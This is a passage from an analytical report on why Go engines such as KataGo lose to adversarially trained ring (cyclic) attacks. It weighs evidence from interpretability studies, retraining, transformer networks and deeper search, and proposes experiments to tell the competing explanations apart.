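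Even so, the first two pairs give the faulty-counting reading some support, because the network reacts to the closing of the loop even though the liberties stay the same, as Wu's hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts that an excess count builds up around the ring over many layers before the forecast goes wrong. The similarity up to layer 25 doesn't rule this out, because a count stored in one channel at a few dozen points could be missed among more than 90,000 numbers per layer. But nobody has shown that KataGo contains a count that is right for the broken ring and too high for the closed one.

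It is also possible, as the missing-concept reading has it, that these channels belong to one of many detectors for particular shapes, one that happens to treat closed rings as safe. In that case, the engine can't have a problem with large groups in general, because KataGo evaluates the broken ring quite differently even though it is just as large.

The same few channels respond in three different positions, one of them built by hand rather than found by an optimiser. The adversarial-example reading doesn't predict this. A version of it based on superposition could still be right if a closed ring activates a particular set of overlapping features, but that overlap would be a consistent error about rings rather than a scattered weakness that happened to show up there.

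### Starting with eyes

Nobody seems to have published a mechanistic study of the cyclic failure in 2025 or 2026, and the comparison by Wang and colleagues remains the most direct look at it. That comparison includes no intervention like Du's on ladders, such as overwriting M4 and K15 to see whether the forecast recovers. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Du wrote that she had not looked into the cyclic attack and that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting "didn't get very far". She still thought a rough explanation of the attack was probably not hard to find.

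In his response to the ladder study, Wu strongly recommended investigating eyes before liberties. He expects the networks to track a fuzzier count than literal liberties, which would make it hard to decide whether an internal number was right or wrong. Eyes are more clear-cut, and the network only has to count up to two of them.

A miscount of eyes should also have a more predictable effect on the forecast than a miscount of liberties, which matters only in some positions. If all the neighbouring groups have two eyes, for example, a surrounded ring without eyes is dead however many liberties the network gives it. Someone who found the network's liberty count and altered it in such a position might see no change in the forecast and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the count.

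## Evidence from retraining and from a different network design

Nobody has yet found a liberty count inside KataGo, but researchers can also test what its networks have learned by changing the training games or the network's design and seeing whether the weakness goes away. KataGo's developer began changing the training games soon after the first attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues then tried training on far more ring games and, separately, using a network without convolutional layers.

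### What training on rings should do

If an engine trains on many games in which a large ring is in danger, all three readings predict that it will get better at judging similar rings. Their predictions differ for other kinds of rings, such as a much larger one or one with a different group inside.

If the missing-concept reading is right and the engine relies on many narrow patterns, training will add patterns for the rings that appear in training. The engine will stay vulnerable to other rings until training includes them too.

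If the faulty-counting reading is right, training might replace the running sum with a correct count. That would fix the engine's handling of all rings at once, and would be strong evidence that a single error had caused the losses. But training might instead keep the sum and add corrections, such as a detector for closed loops that lowers the total. If the detector recognised only the kinds of loop seen in training, the engine would be hard to distinguish from one that had relied on narrow patterns all along.

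If the losses show ordinary adversarial vulnerability, the defence should hold against the old attack and fail against a new one, as has usually happened with defences for image classifiers. We would have no particular reason to expect the new attack to use rings, unless rings are still the easiest weakness to find.

A general cure would therefore have told us a lot. There wasn't one, so the evidence lies in how the repairs failed.

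### KataGo's training on ring positions

Self-play seldom produces a large ring in danger, so since December 2022 Wu has started some of KataGo's self-play games from positions modelled on the cyclic attack. The share of these games rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent after Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's training already used other special starting positions, including a notoriously complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. About 14% of its self-play games start from special positions of some kind.

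The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but KataGo eventually stopped losing to it altogether. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues did the same against the two later networks.

| KataGo network | Time with ring positions in training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
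|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

The results show that more than a year of ring training had not made KataGo safe. The rising numbers don't mean that it got worse at rings, because each row has a different adversary. The last adversary took only 293 GPU-days (days of work for a single graphics processor) of additional training. That is less than 1% of the computation used to train the network it beat, or about 9% counting the earlier training the adversary built on. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

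The adversary that beat the December 2023 network almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that ring training had left fewer ways to win, so the adversary had to specialise. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. It fell faster than the win rate had after December 2022. Perhaps KataGo had learned something about rings in general that made the new kind easier to learn, but a single recurring shape may just be easy to memorise. KataGo still lost to the next adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring around a different inner group.

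Pelrine copied both attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. According to FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, he needed more than 20 attempts before he first won with the recurring shape, at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits after two failures.

His win at 512 visits suggests that KataGo had learned to detect some of the danger. Near the end, Pelrine played a move that threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring and also took one of the ring's liberties. Saving the tail would have lost the whole ring, and KataGo apparently detected this and gave up the tail. It could then still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing part of the inner group, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. KataGo had detected the danger in time in many of his failed attempts, so Pelrine had learned to make the last threat look like an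 ordinary, valuable capture.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer wanted to keep the engine strong in normal play and gave only a tiny share of its games to rings. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some of that strength. They started from the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the engine trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest self-play. The adversary then trained against the improved engine.

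The 18% share is more than 200 times the share KataGo began with, though the run was much shorter. The engine also played through the whole attack, from an empty board to the capture, instead of starting from positions someone had written down.

In each round of defence, the engine, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. Those continued wins don't necessarily mean that it had learned a general rule, because its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play very weak Go apart from the one attack they rely on.

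The adversaries recovered each time, with varying success. The ninth-round adversary won 59% of its games against the final engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and all its predecessors took 26% as much computation as training the engine. This adversary also beat the engines from all earlier rounds, so nothing the engine learned along the way had prepared it for this attack. At 4,096 visits, the final engine was about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary play than the network it started from, but still far stronger than any human.

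All nine adversaries attacked a ring, differing mainly in what they put inside it. The first used a small living group and got the victim to make an eye in its ring. The second built a very large inner group. In rounds four to six, the adversary started with its own territory and let the victim invade, cut off the inner group and close the ring around it. The next two adversaries used inner groups with kos, and the last used a small diamond. These differences hardly matter to a human player. The inner group usually has few liberties and no good way to gain more, so an amateur can capture it before the ring is lost. Tseng and colleagues think someone who could beat one of these attacks would almost certainly beat them all.

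They also trained two adversaries that had played no part in the nine rounds. One started from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had learned to use rings, but still found a ring attack. With less than 5% as much computation as the final engine, it won 81% of games against the engine at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished original adversary and won 91% and 5%. The nine rounds therefore gave the engine some protection. Adversaries from outside those rounds could still beat it at low search, but they usually lost when it searched more.

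The attack that won 81% is also evidence about what goes wrong. The adversary gets the victim to build a ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. The gap has two empty points, and if the opponent takes one, the owner connects through the other. Finally, the adversary threatens to split a joint, the victim connects, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

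So the victim's own move left its ring in atari. The victim's search chose that move, so its network had evaluated the resulting position, with every stone of the ring marked as having exactly one liberty, and still didn't treat the ring as lost. Wu has suggested that the network miscounts eyes, which might explain this. But a group with two eyes has at least two liberties, so a network that credits a ring in atari with two eyes has failed to connect its concept of an eye with the liberty count in its input. This is some of the clearest evidence for the version of the missing-concept reading in which the engine has the relevant concepts but doesn't always connect them.

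### A transformer loses rings too

All the engines known to be vulnerable before 2024 very probably used convolutional networks, and Wu had proposed that convolution was part of the cause. A vision transformer cuts the board into small patches, here two points by two, and in every layer each patch can take in information from any other, so the network doesn't have to pass information along a group step by step.

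Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch on games against itself, using the same inputs as KataGo's networks. They estimate that its Elo rating is 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3,877), and that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Although that share is small, such a weak player is very unlikely to have won by playing good Go, as was also the case against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* reports that Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting.

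The retrained adversary had its own style, with crowded boards and small inner groups. To test whether it had found a flaw peculiar to transformers, the researchers trained a small convolutional network under the same conditions. The adversary beat that network too, without having trained against it. Both networks became vulnerable early in training. Each time the researchers moved to a larger transformer, which started from random weights, the vulnerability disappeared but quickly came back as the new network learned from the old one's games. The networks seem to pick up the flaw as they learn to play well. The convolutional network picked it up at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust at any given level.

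The transformer's sixteen layers should in principle be enough to follow a long ring. If one layer works out which stones are connected within two steps, the next can combine those results to cover four, and five layers can cover 32. Smaller boards should also make the task easier, but the adversary still won on 13-by-13 boards, and the transformer misjudged a ring position that the researchers built by hand on an 11-by-11 board, even at 512 visits. The researchers could not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

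The result refutes the claim that convolution is necessary for the weakness. It does not refute the rest of Wu's explanation, because large rings in danger were just as rare in the transformer's training. The transformer's self-play games included none of KataGo's special positions, neither the rings nor the flying dagger. One of the professionals, Ryan Li, played the flying dagger against it, gained an early advantage and won. He agreed to avoid that opening in a second game, which the transformer won. The transformer therefore had trouble with another rare pattern, one that involved neither a ring nor a trained adversary. The comparison with the rings is limited, though, because people also find the flying dagger hard, and they don't have that difficulty with the rings.

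Tseng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be self-play, in which neither side has a reason to challenge a misjudgement that both share.

### A hybrid network trained on human games

An experiment with a hybrid network makes self-play a less likely cause of the losses. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) compared two ten-block networks, one fully convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks and seven convolutional ones. Both learned from a million games by strong human players on Tygem, an online Go platform, and neither had played against itself on the full-sized board.

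The researchers took one position from each of 24 games that the original adversary had played against KataGo, all with a ring already on the board. Each network played the adversary 30 times from each position, for a total of 720 games per network. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the hybrid lost 24%.

They also tested how well the networks predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A network that always output 0, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network was thus confidently wrong about the rings. The hybrid did no better on average than that baseline, but it could also have been confidently right about roughly three rings in four and confidently wrong about the rest, which would fit its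 losses.

This is the best result for the view that network design matters. The two networks had the same training games and nearly the same strength, so the transformer blocks probably made the difference. They also made the hybrid much better at predicting ladders. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the hybrid. KataGo had also become very good against the original adversary before new ones beat it, and the pure transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the adversary until the adversary had trained against it. The hybrid's 24% therefore doesn't show how it would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

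The convolutional network's result is more informative because the network misjudged rings badly even though it had learned from human games, and humans know how to defend a ring. Self-play therefore can't be necessary for the weakness either. KataGo, the transformer and this network all lacked training games in which the safety of a large ring was in question.

Nobody seems to have published the other obvious test of Wu's proposal, which is to train a convolutional network with filters much wider than three points. Wider filters would carry information around a ring in fewer steps without otherwise changing the design.

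### Why the repairs don't carry over

These experiments could mean that the engines still lack a concept that covers all rings, that adversarial training generalises as poorly in Go as it does for images, or that the engines were trained on too few kinds of ring. These explanations are mostly compatible.

The course of events fits the comparison with image classifiers well, since they also tend to resist the kind of change they have trained on and to fail on others. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which is why Tseng and colleagues ran out of budget after nine rounds. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make an engine safe, and that the shortage of attacks is the main obstacle.

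But in Go, nearly all the "other" attacks were variations on a theme that people recognise at once. Tseng and colleagues trained 15 adversaries, and 14 of them used rings. That count overstates the evidence that the engines have one specific weakness rather than many scattered ones, because 13 of the 15 began as copies of adversaries that already attacked rings, and an optimiser tends to refine whatever already works. Only two started from a stage before the ring attack. One found rings again, and the other found a way to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing. Two cases are too few to estimate how common ring weaknesses are among all the weaknesses an engine has. The other 13 do establish that every search for another losing ring found one.

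Wu's comments on the 2024 results explain why there might always be one. He doesn't think it means much which variant an adversary settles on, because nothing pushes an adversary to search further once it has found a ring that works. There are many kinds of ring. The ring may be large or small, and solid or loosely connected. It may have a big eye, a small one or none. The inner group may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing against a group outside it, trying to make eyes, or both. There may also be a ko, or a second ring inside the first. With three sizes of ring, these distinctions give 648 combinations, not counting differences in liberties. A few hundred hand-written positions would cover only a small part of them.

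Wu points out that ordinary capturing races vary just as much, and that even professionals find some of them difficult after a lifetime of study. Self-play covers these races reasonably well. He thinks too little of what the networks learn from them carries over to rings, which are too rare to learn about separately. That leaves many flaws, including some in positions that people find simple.

This explanation attributes the problem to a lack of data, but if it is right, most of the missing-concept reading is right too. A person doesn't need 648 lessons, and an engine that has to learn each kind of ring separately lacks the general knowledge that makes so many lessons unnecessary, whatever the reason. More varied examples might eventually supply that knowledge, or they might only fill the gaps one by one until finding another became impractical for attackers.

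These experiments weaken the faulty-counting reading. Its simplest version, that convolution causes a single error which training could correct, predicted neither the transformer's losses nor the slow, piecemeal repairs. A looser version is still possible, in which networks of any design might learn a running sum and retraining might then add corrections for particular rings without replacing the sum. That would explain the results, but so would a collection of separate patterns with no running sum.

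Some of the benefit of retraining carried over from one kind of ring to another. The December 2023 network lost to a recurring shape, which suggests that fewer attacks still worked against it, and the engine from the nine rounds withstood both outside attackers at 4,096 visits. These gains are partial, but they are larger than we would expect if the engines had only memorised the games they lost.

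### KataGo's networks since 2024

The May 2024 network is the latest for which anyone has published results against a newly trained ring attacker. The KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger convolutional networks that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack those because doing so would have required adapting their software.

In 2026 KataGo also switched to transformers for its strongest networks. AI Sensei, a website that offers computer analysis of Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. The announcement doesn't mention rings, and better reading of normal fights doesn't guarantee better reading of rings, since KataGo was already superhuman at normal fights when it lost to the first adversary.

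The earlier transformer's 78% loss rate doesn't carry over to these networks either, because that transformer had never trained on ring positions, whereas KataGo's training had included them for more than three years by 2026. The new networks combine two changes that each helped separately, ring positions in the training data and layers that can relate distant points directly. They probably handle the known attacks well. But a new adversary beat each of the three ring-trained KataGo networks that researchers attacked between 2023 and 2024, so it would be rash to assume the current networks are safe until somebody trains an adversary against them.

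## Evidence from deeper search and from attacks without loops

KataGo's search usually doesn't play out the capture of a ring in time to correct the network's mistake, even though the code in its search tree applies the capture rule correctly to groups of any shape. Search also provides evidence about whether rings are KataGo's one serious weakness or one of many. Researchers have found several attacks that need no ring, and most of them stop working when the engine searches more.

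### How a wrong value hides the saving move

Suppose White has almost surrounded Black's ring and it is Black's turn. Black can save the ring or take some points elsewhere. The network expects Black to win in either case, with a probability of 97% after the saving move and 99% after the move elsewhere. In fact the move elsewhere loses, because White can then capture the ring with three more moves, whatever Black replies. The network treats the ring as safe, so it gives each of these three moves a policy probability of only 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

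The search distributes its visits by the PUCT formula. When all the available moves have the same value estimate, each gets a share of the visits roughly equal to its policy probability. So this is what happens at first to the visits that follow Black's move elsewhere:

| White's moves towards the capture | Share of visits that get this far | Network's estimate for Black |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 99% |
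| One | 1 in 20 | 99% |
| Two | 1 in 400 | 99% |
| Three (the ring comes off the board) | 1 in 8,000 | 2% |

After 8,000 visits, the search has probably reached the capture about once. The move elsewhere then averages 98.99%, still well above the 97% for the saving move.

That one position makes White's third move look much better for White than the alternatives, so the search returns to it more often and the average starts to fall. It drops below 97% once about 2% of the visits end beyond the capture. But Black has many other moves elsewhere, each also starting at about 99%, and in a plain tree search the refutation of one does not carry over to the next. The engine also tends to play the move with the most visits, so the saving move has to catch up with the visits already spent on the others.

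The number of visits needed to find the capture rises steeply as the capture takes more moves or the network assigns those moves lower probabilities. With a fourth White move at 5%, only one visit in 160,000 would reach the capture. With three moves at 1% each, it would be one in a million. The search uses the same network to choose moves for both sides, so when the engine plays Black, its search misses White's attack as well as Black's need to defend.

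### Up to a billion visits

Wang and colleagues' adversary won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at one million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, a move takes more than an hour even on a high-end home computer. With so few games, the true win rates could be anywhere from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million, so the difference between the two settings may be due to chance. Both rates are clearly below the 97% at 4,096 visits.

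These win rates understate how often KataGo reached a losing position. At a million visits, the adversary lost nine of 50 games, but in five of those it had a forced win and then made a mistake. KataGo therefore lost, or should have lost, 46 of the 50 games.

More search could lower the adversary's win rate without improving KataGo's judgement of rings, because it also makes KataGo's moves harder to predict and might lead it to build fewer rings. To separate these effects, the team's Go expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each showing the last point at which it could still have won. The researchers then increased the number of visits and checked whether KataGo preferred a winning move. They did the same with six positions in which the capture came just three moves after the decisive mistake.

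| Visits | Ten chosen positions solved | Six positions with a quick capture solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search clearly helps in these positions, but they come from games against an earlier adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against much deeper search, and its traps take more moves to close. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins from the games with less search. Two extra moves include one more by White, which in the example above makes the capture twenty times harder to reach. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose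 a losing move in all five.

This persistence fits a systematic mistake about a kind of group better than it fits scattered fragility. KataGo's network overrates the ring in position after position of the search tree, though each position has a slightly different arrangement of stones. If the misjudgement depended on an exact arrangement, as the panda's misclassification depends on exact pixel values, it should come and go from one position to the next and partly cancel out in the average. The adversary trained against engines that search, so it will have favoured errors that last, but it could only find errors that already existed.

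### Does the network lack the concept, or the whole engine?

The missing-concept explanation is easier to defend for the network than for the whole engine. KataGo's code defines group, liberty and capture exactly, and with unlimited search the engine would never misjudge a ring. One could therefore say that the engine has the concepts and is only slow to apply them.

But knowing when to take stones off the board is only part of understanding capture. If a ring has six liberties and the group attacking it has ten, a person who can count them sees at once that the ring will lose the race. KataGo's search has to fill the liberties one by one, with sensible moves for both sides, before the code does anything. The standard set out earlier requires a liberty count that affects a player's moves before the capture, but the code supplies one only for groups with three liberties or fewer, which is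 often too late.

Search thus substitutes for the concept, and does so fairly well when the capture is close. But a frozen network learns nothing from a capture that search finds, so the engine has to find it again in the next game. It seems that the network lacks something and that search, at any practical setting, only partly makes up for it.

### Passing too soon

The first successful attack on KataGo did not involve capturing rings. The adversary takes one corner, scatters a few stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is dominant, and passes. If KataGo passes too, the game ends. Two people would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. But under the computer rules used in these games, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, and the code removes dead stones only from areas enclosed by groups that are provably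 alive. Most of KataGo's territory therefore doesn't count, while the adversary's corner does.

This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. KataGo's training and setup count against some people's suspicion that it was following human scoring customs. It had trained on these computer rules more than on any other set, it receives the rules as an input, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play.

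The attack doesn't require skill. A version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win.

A little search stops the attack. When KataGo had eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. An adversary that also simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at eight visits but only 8% at 16, and the attack no longer worked at 32. Little search should be enough, as the worked example suggests, because two passes end the game and the code scores the final board exactly, so the search has to look only two moves ahead.

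Wang and colleagues also stopped the attack with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass until its only legal moves are inside its own provably safe territory. The passing adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. But the patch created a new weakness. In a seki, a local standoff, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right choice may be to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions against the patched KataGo, which could not pass and had to play the losing move. The same adversary lost to unpatched KataGo.

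### Two stones for nothing

The gift attack exploits superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as that network. It works like this:

1. KataGo has one stone next to a dead group of the adversary's. It adds a second stone, for no good reason.
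2. The adversary captures both stones by playing one of its own.
3. KataGo would like to capture that stone in return, but this would restore the position from before step 1, so superko forbids it.
4. The adversary plays there again, makes a second eye and brings its dead group back to life.

KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its input grids marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule. *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo's win forecast had reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when the offer was still harmless. At move 344 the same kind of offer revived a large group, and at move 366 KataGo repeated the mistake on the other side of the board and lost its lead.

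This adversary's win rate falls faster with more search than the win rates of the best ring attackers. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against the network without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo didn't give away the stones, even though he had set up the right shapes. The researchers suspect that moves elsewhere on the board must have just the right value, so that KataGo neither plays them instead nor searches the gift too deeply. People find that balance hard to judge, so this attack resembles an adversarial image more than the ring attack does.

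### Ladders, long plans and added stones

Go players knew of other weak spots before anyone trained an adversary. Engines often misread ladders, especially early in a game, even with thousands of visits per move. A ladder may take dozens of moves to play out. KataGo avoids most of these errors because its inputs include information about ladders.

Wang and colleagues also describe a hand-built position in which Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by joining them all. The rule for Black is simple. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any other two. The joined columns surround a large White group, which Black can then capture. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. A person can easily understand this plan, but it fails if Black misses a single reply.

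Lan and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to the small changes that fool image classifiers. Wang and colleagues report that Lan's team added two moves to a position, chosen so that KataGo's estimate at 800 visits hardly changed, and that this could make KataGo play badly when it had fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move. This objection matters more for beating KataGo in a real game than for understanding how the network works. The result supports the adversarial-example reading quite directly, because a change that hardly affected the position had a large effect on the output.

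The attack on AlphaZero by Timbers and colleagues is harder to interpret. Their copy of AlphaZero has never played a person, and Wang and colleagues estimate its strength as between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. The published paper contains little about what the attack does on the board. An earlier draft reportedly describes an error in evaluating passes near the end of the game, which would make the attack similar to the passing attack.

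### One weakness or many?

| Weakness | Cause | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|
| Passing attack | Scoring convention | Gone at 32 visits |
| Seki attack | The patch that restricts passing | None, because the patch overrules the search |
| Gift attack | Repetition rule | Wins 91% at 512 visits, much weaker at high settings |
| Ladders | Long reading | Errors remain at thousands of visits in engines without ladder inputs |
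| Separate columns | Long reading | Not reported |
| Two added moves | Unknown | Shown only below 50 visits |
| Attack on AlphaZero | Unclear, possibly passing | Win rate falls from 90% to 65% at 800 visits |
| Cyclic attack | Loops | Still wins 72% at ten million visits |

The variety of attacks favours general vulnerability. Five of the adversaries described so far began from networks that didn't already attack rings. Only two of them ended up attacking rings, while the others found the passing attack, seki and the gift. No single missing idea about Go would explain all of these. They look more like the errors an optimiser would find in any large trained network, where it exploits whichever is easiest to reach and then finds another once somebody fixes the first.

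But the cyclic attack is more informative than the others. The seki attack exploits a patch that the researchers added. The pass and gift attacks depend on conventions that differ between rule sets, and a person who had learned Go under other rules might get them wrong too. The cyclic attack depends on capture, which is part of every version of Go. It is the only attack in the table known to beat KataGo in most games at very high visit counts, and new variants have appeared after each round of retraining. A general tendency to fail doesn't explain why this one describable kind of position remains a weakness despite deep search and retraining.

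Delay could be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Search easily catches a mistake that is punished within a move or two, as with passing and the gift. A large ring takes many moves to capture, so the attack might work against search because it is slow, not because the network's error about rings is unusually deep. Ladders support this idea, since they are also slow and cause errors even with a good deal of search. But any large group with several liberties takes a long time to capture, and if KataGo misjudged all such groups as badly as it misjudges rings, an adversary wouldn't need to build rings. The original adversary settled on rings while it was still having trouble against search, and only later learned to make the capture take longer.

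About 40% of the way through its training, the adversary was already beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups, most of which were not rings. It surrounded the group with single stones in atari and with kos. KataGo would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect its stones, and lose the whole group on the next move. This version of the adversary won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, because the search needed to see only one move further. But KataGo's network still made the mistake on groups without a loop, even though its input correctly marked their last two liberties. An adversary later trained from this stage got the retrained KataGo to make the same fatal connection in a ring. A counting error that occurs only on loops can't explain both cases. The network seems to have a broader difficulty relating a large group's liberties to its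 survival, and this difficulty is worst or easiest to exploit in rings.

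## Tests that could tell the readings apart

Most of the evidence so far comes from games the engines lost, and all three readings predict those losses. An engine can lose its ring because it has no general way to count liberties, because it counts some of them twice, or because the position stops it from using a sound count. All three also predict that the attack should work on other engines, since engines trained in similar ways could easily share a missing concept, a counting method or a fragile feature.

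Failed defences don't tell the two readings apart either. After the adversary was retrained against the May 2023 version of KataGo, Wang and colleagues published a win in which the ring had moved from a corner of the board to the middle of one side. The retrained adversary won 56% of its games against its original victim, down from 97%. KataGo may have learned a pattern that covered only corner rings, or corrected its liberty count only in corners. It may also be that any defence just drives the attacker to another weak spot.

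A useful test has to measure something the readings disagree about, so each reading needs a strict version:

- Missing-concept: the engine judges groups by many narrow patterns, or has the right concepts but doesn't connect them.
- Adversarial-example: the engine's liberty count is right even for rings, but certain positions keep it from affecting the engine's play.
- Faulty-counting: the engine counts the liberties of every group by the same running sum.

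None of these tests can rule out the looser adversarial-example reading, that an optimiser found the failure in the usual way.

The predictions below are inferences from the strict versions of the readings, not forecasts published by their supporters. "New" marks a proposal original to this report.

| Test | Missing-concept | Adversarial-example | Faulty-counting | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open and closed loops | Errors follow no rule, or liberties make no difference | Isolated errors that small changes remove | Closed loops overrated by a predictable amount | Wu's edits; varying size and liberties is new |
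| 2. Loops without an attacker | Many errors, also on other rare shapes | Few errors | Many errors, but only on loops | New |
| 3. Consistency of group, liberties and capture | They contradict one another | All correct, but the move is wrong | They agree on a liberty count that is too high | New |
| 4. Correcting the count | Helps with some shapes or none | Nothing to correct | The engine defends the ring | Du's ladder method; its use on liberties is new |
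| 5. Training on some loops | Gains fade as loops become less similar | Gains carry over, but a new attack still works | All loops improve together if training repairs the count | New |
| 6. The same positions for people | Closed loops no harder than open ones | Closed loops no harder than open ones | No firm prediction | New |

### Open and closed loops of different sizes

Minimal pairs are the easiest test to start with, and Chen and colleagues' 2026 study of atari and the language model LoGos is a good example. Each pair of boards was based on a position from a professional game and had one move that gave atari on only one board and a control move that gave atari on neither. Where one player was too far ahead, they added the same distant moves to both boards. LoGos classified the control move correctly on both boards in 91.8% of pairs, compared with 14.6% for the other move.

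LoGos gave the same answer for both boards in 83.9% of pairs, but when its answers differed, they differed in the right direction about nine times in ten, so the low figure doesn't mean that it ignored the extra liberty. Its lower accuracy on larger groups may not be due to their size, because the groups came from different positions. The study doesn't test the engines in dispute, and the boards in each pair differ by a liberty, not by the presence of a loop.

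A similar test for KataGo could use a capturing race. A ring without eyes surrounds an enemy group that has two eyes, so the ring can survive only by capturing a group outside it. That group has 16 liberties, none shared with the ring, and the ring's owner moves first. By the rule for simple races, the ring wins if it has at least 16 liberties.

The researcher would vary the ring's liberties from 4 to 20, keep the rest of the board balanced, and record the smallest number at which the engine's value output, without search, favours the ring's owner. They would then repeat the test with the ring opened. The thresholds below are invented for three imaginary engines, all of which judge the open-ring positions correctly.

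| Stones in the loop | Correct threshold | Engine A, closed loop | Engine B, closed loop | Engine C, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | none, always favours the ring | 16 |
| 30 | 16 | 6 | none, always favours the ring | 16 |
| 40 | 16 | 8 | none, always favours the ring | 16, apart from a few layouts |

Engine A would be strong evidence for faulty counting. Its thresholds match the running sum after 40 rounds, when each stone's total covers 81 positions, made up of the stone itself and 40 steps in each direction. If every fifth stone has a liberty, the total is 16 or 17 for all three rings, which actually have four, six and eight liberties. The sum therefore overcounts the smallest ring's liberties by a factor of about four and the largest ring's by about two. If faulty counting is the cause, the error should shrink as loops get longer, whereas an engine that had trouble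 with large groups should do worse on longer loops.

Engine B treats every closed loop as safe regardless of its liberties, which fits the missing-concept reading. Thresholds that varied erratically with the loop's location or the shape of the inner group would fit it too. But engine B might also be miscounting eyes, as Wu has suggested.

Varying the eyes as well would help to separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues quote Wu as saying that he has already spent hours adding such positions to KataGo's training, with examples of the same group with different numbers of liberties, or of eyes that look false but are real. An eye is false if the opponent can destroy it by capturing the stones on one side, but it is real if those stones also connect the long way round a loop. An engine that evaluated each stretch of a ring separately would sometimes classify a living ring as dead, the opposite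 of the usual error.

Engine C evaluates nearly all closed loops correctly but misjudges a few layouts. If moving a distant stone corrected those errors, they would look much more like ordinary adversarial examples.

Wu's edited positions and the pairs that Wang and colleagues built already contrast closed loops with broken ones, but neither varies loop size and liberties systematically. The main confound is that opening a loop changes other things too. For example, a crosscut starts a fight. A small gap may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo still treats a ring with one stone missing as a ring. Researchers should open each loop in several ways and keep the liberty counts above three, as in the example, because KataGo's input marks lower counts.

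### Loops that no attacker has chosen

If KataGo's liberty count is sound and only carefully chosen positions disrupt it, rings that no adversary set up should cause few errors. A program could search archives of professional and amateur games for groups that surround enemy stones and don't have two eyes. A second sample could be rings placed at random in ordinary positions. Both samples need a comparison set of large groups that are about as rare and have as few liberties, but don't form loops. Errors only on the rings would favour faulty counting, while errors on the comparison groups as well would favour a broader lack of concepts.

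Chen and colleagues used KataGo's estimates as the answer key, but this test needs another way to decide which forecasts are wrong, because KataGo is the engine being tested. Either the positions would have to be simple enough for a program to work out every line of play, or a panel of strong players would have to judge them.

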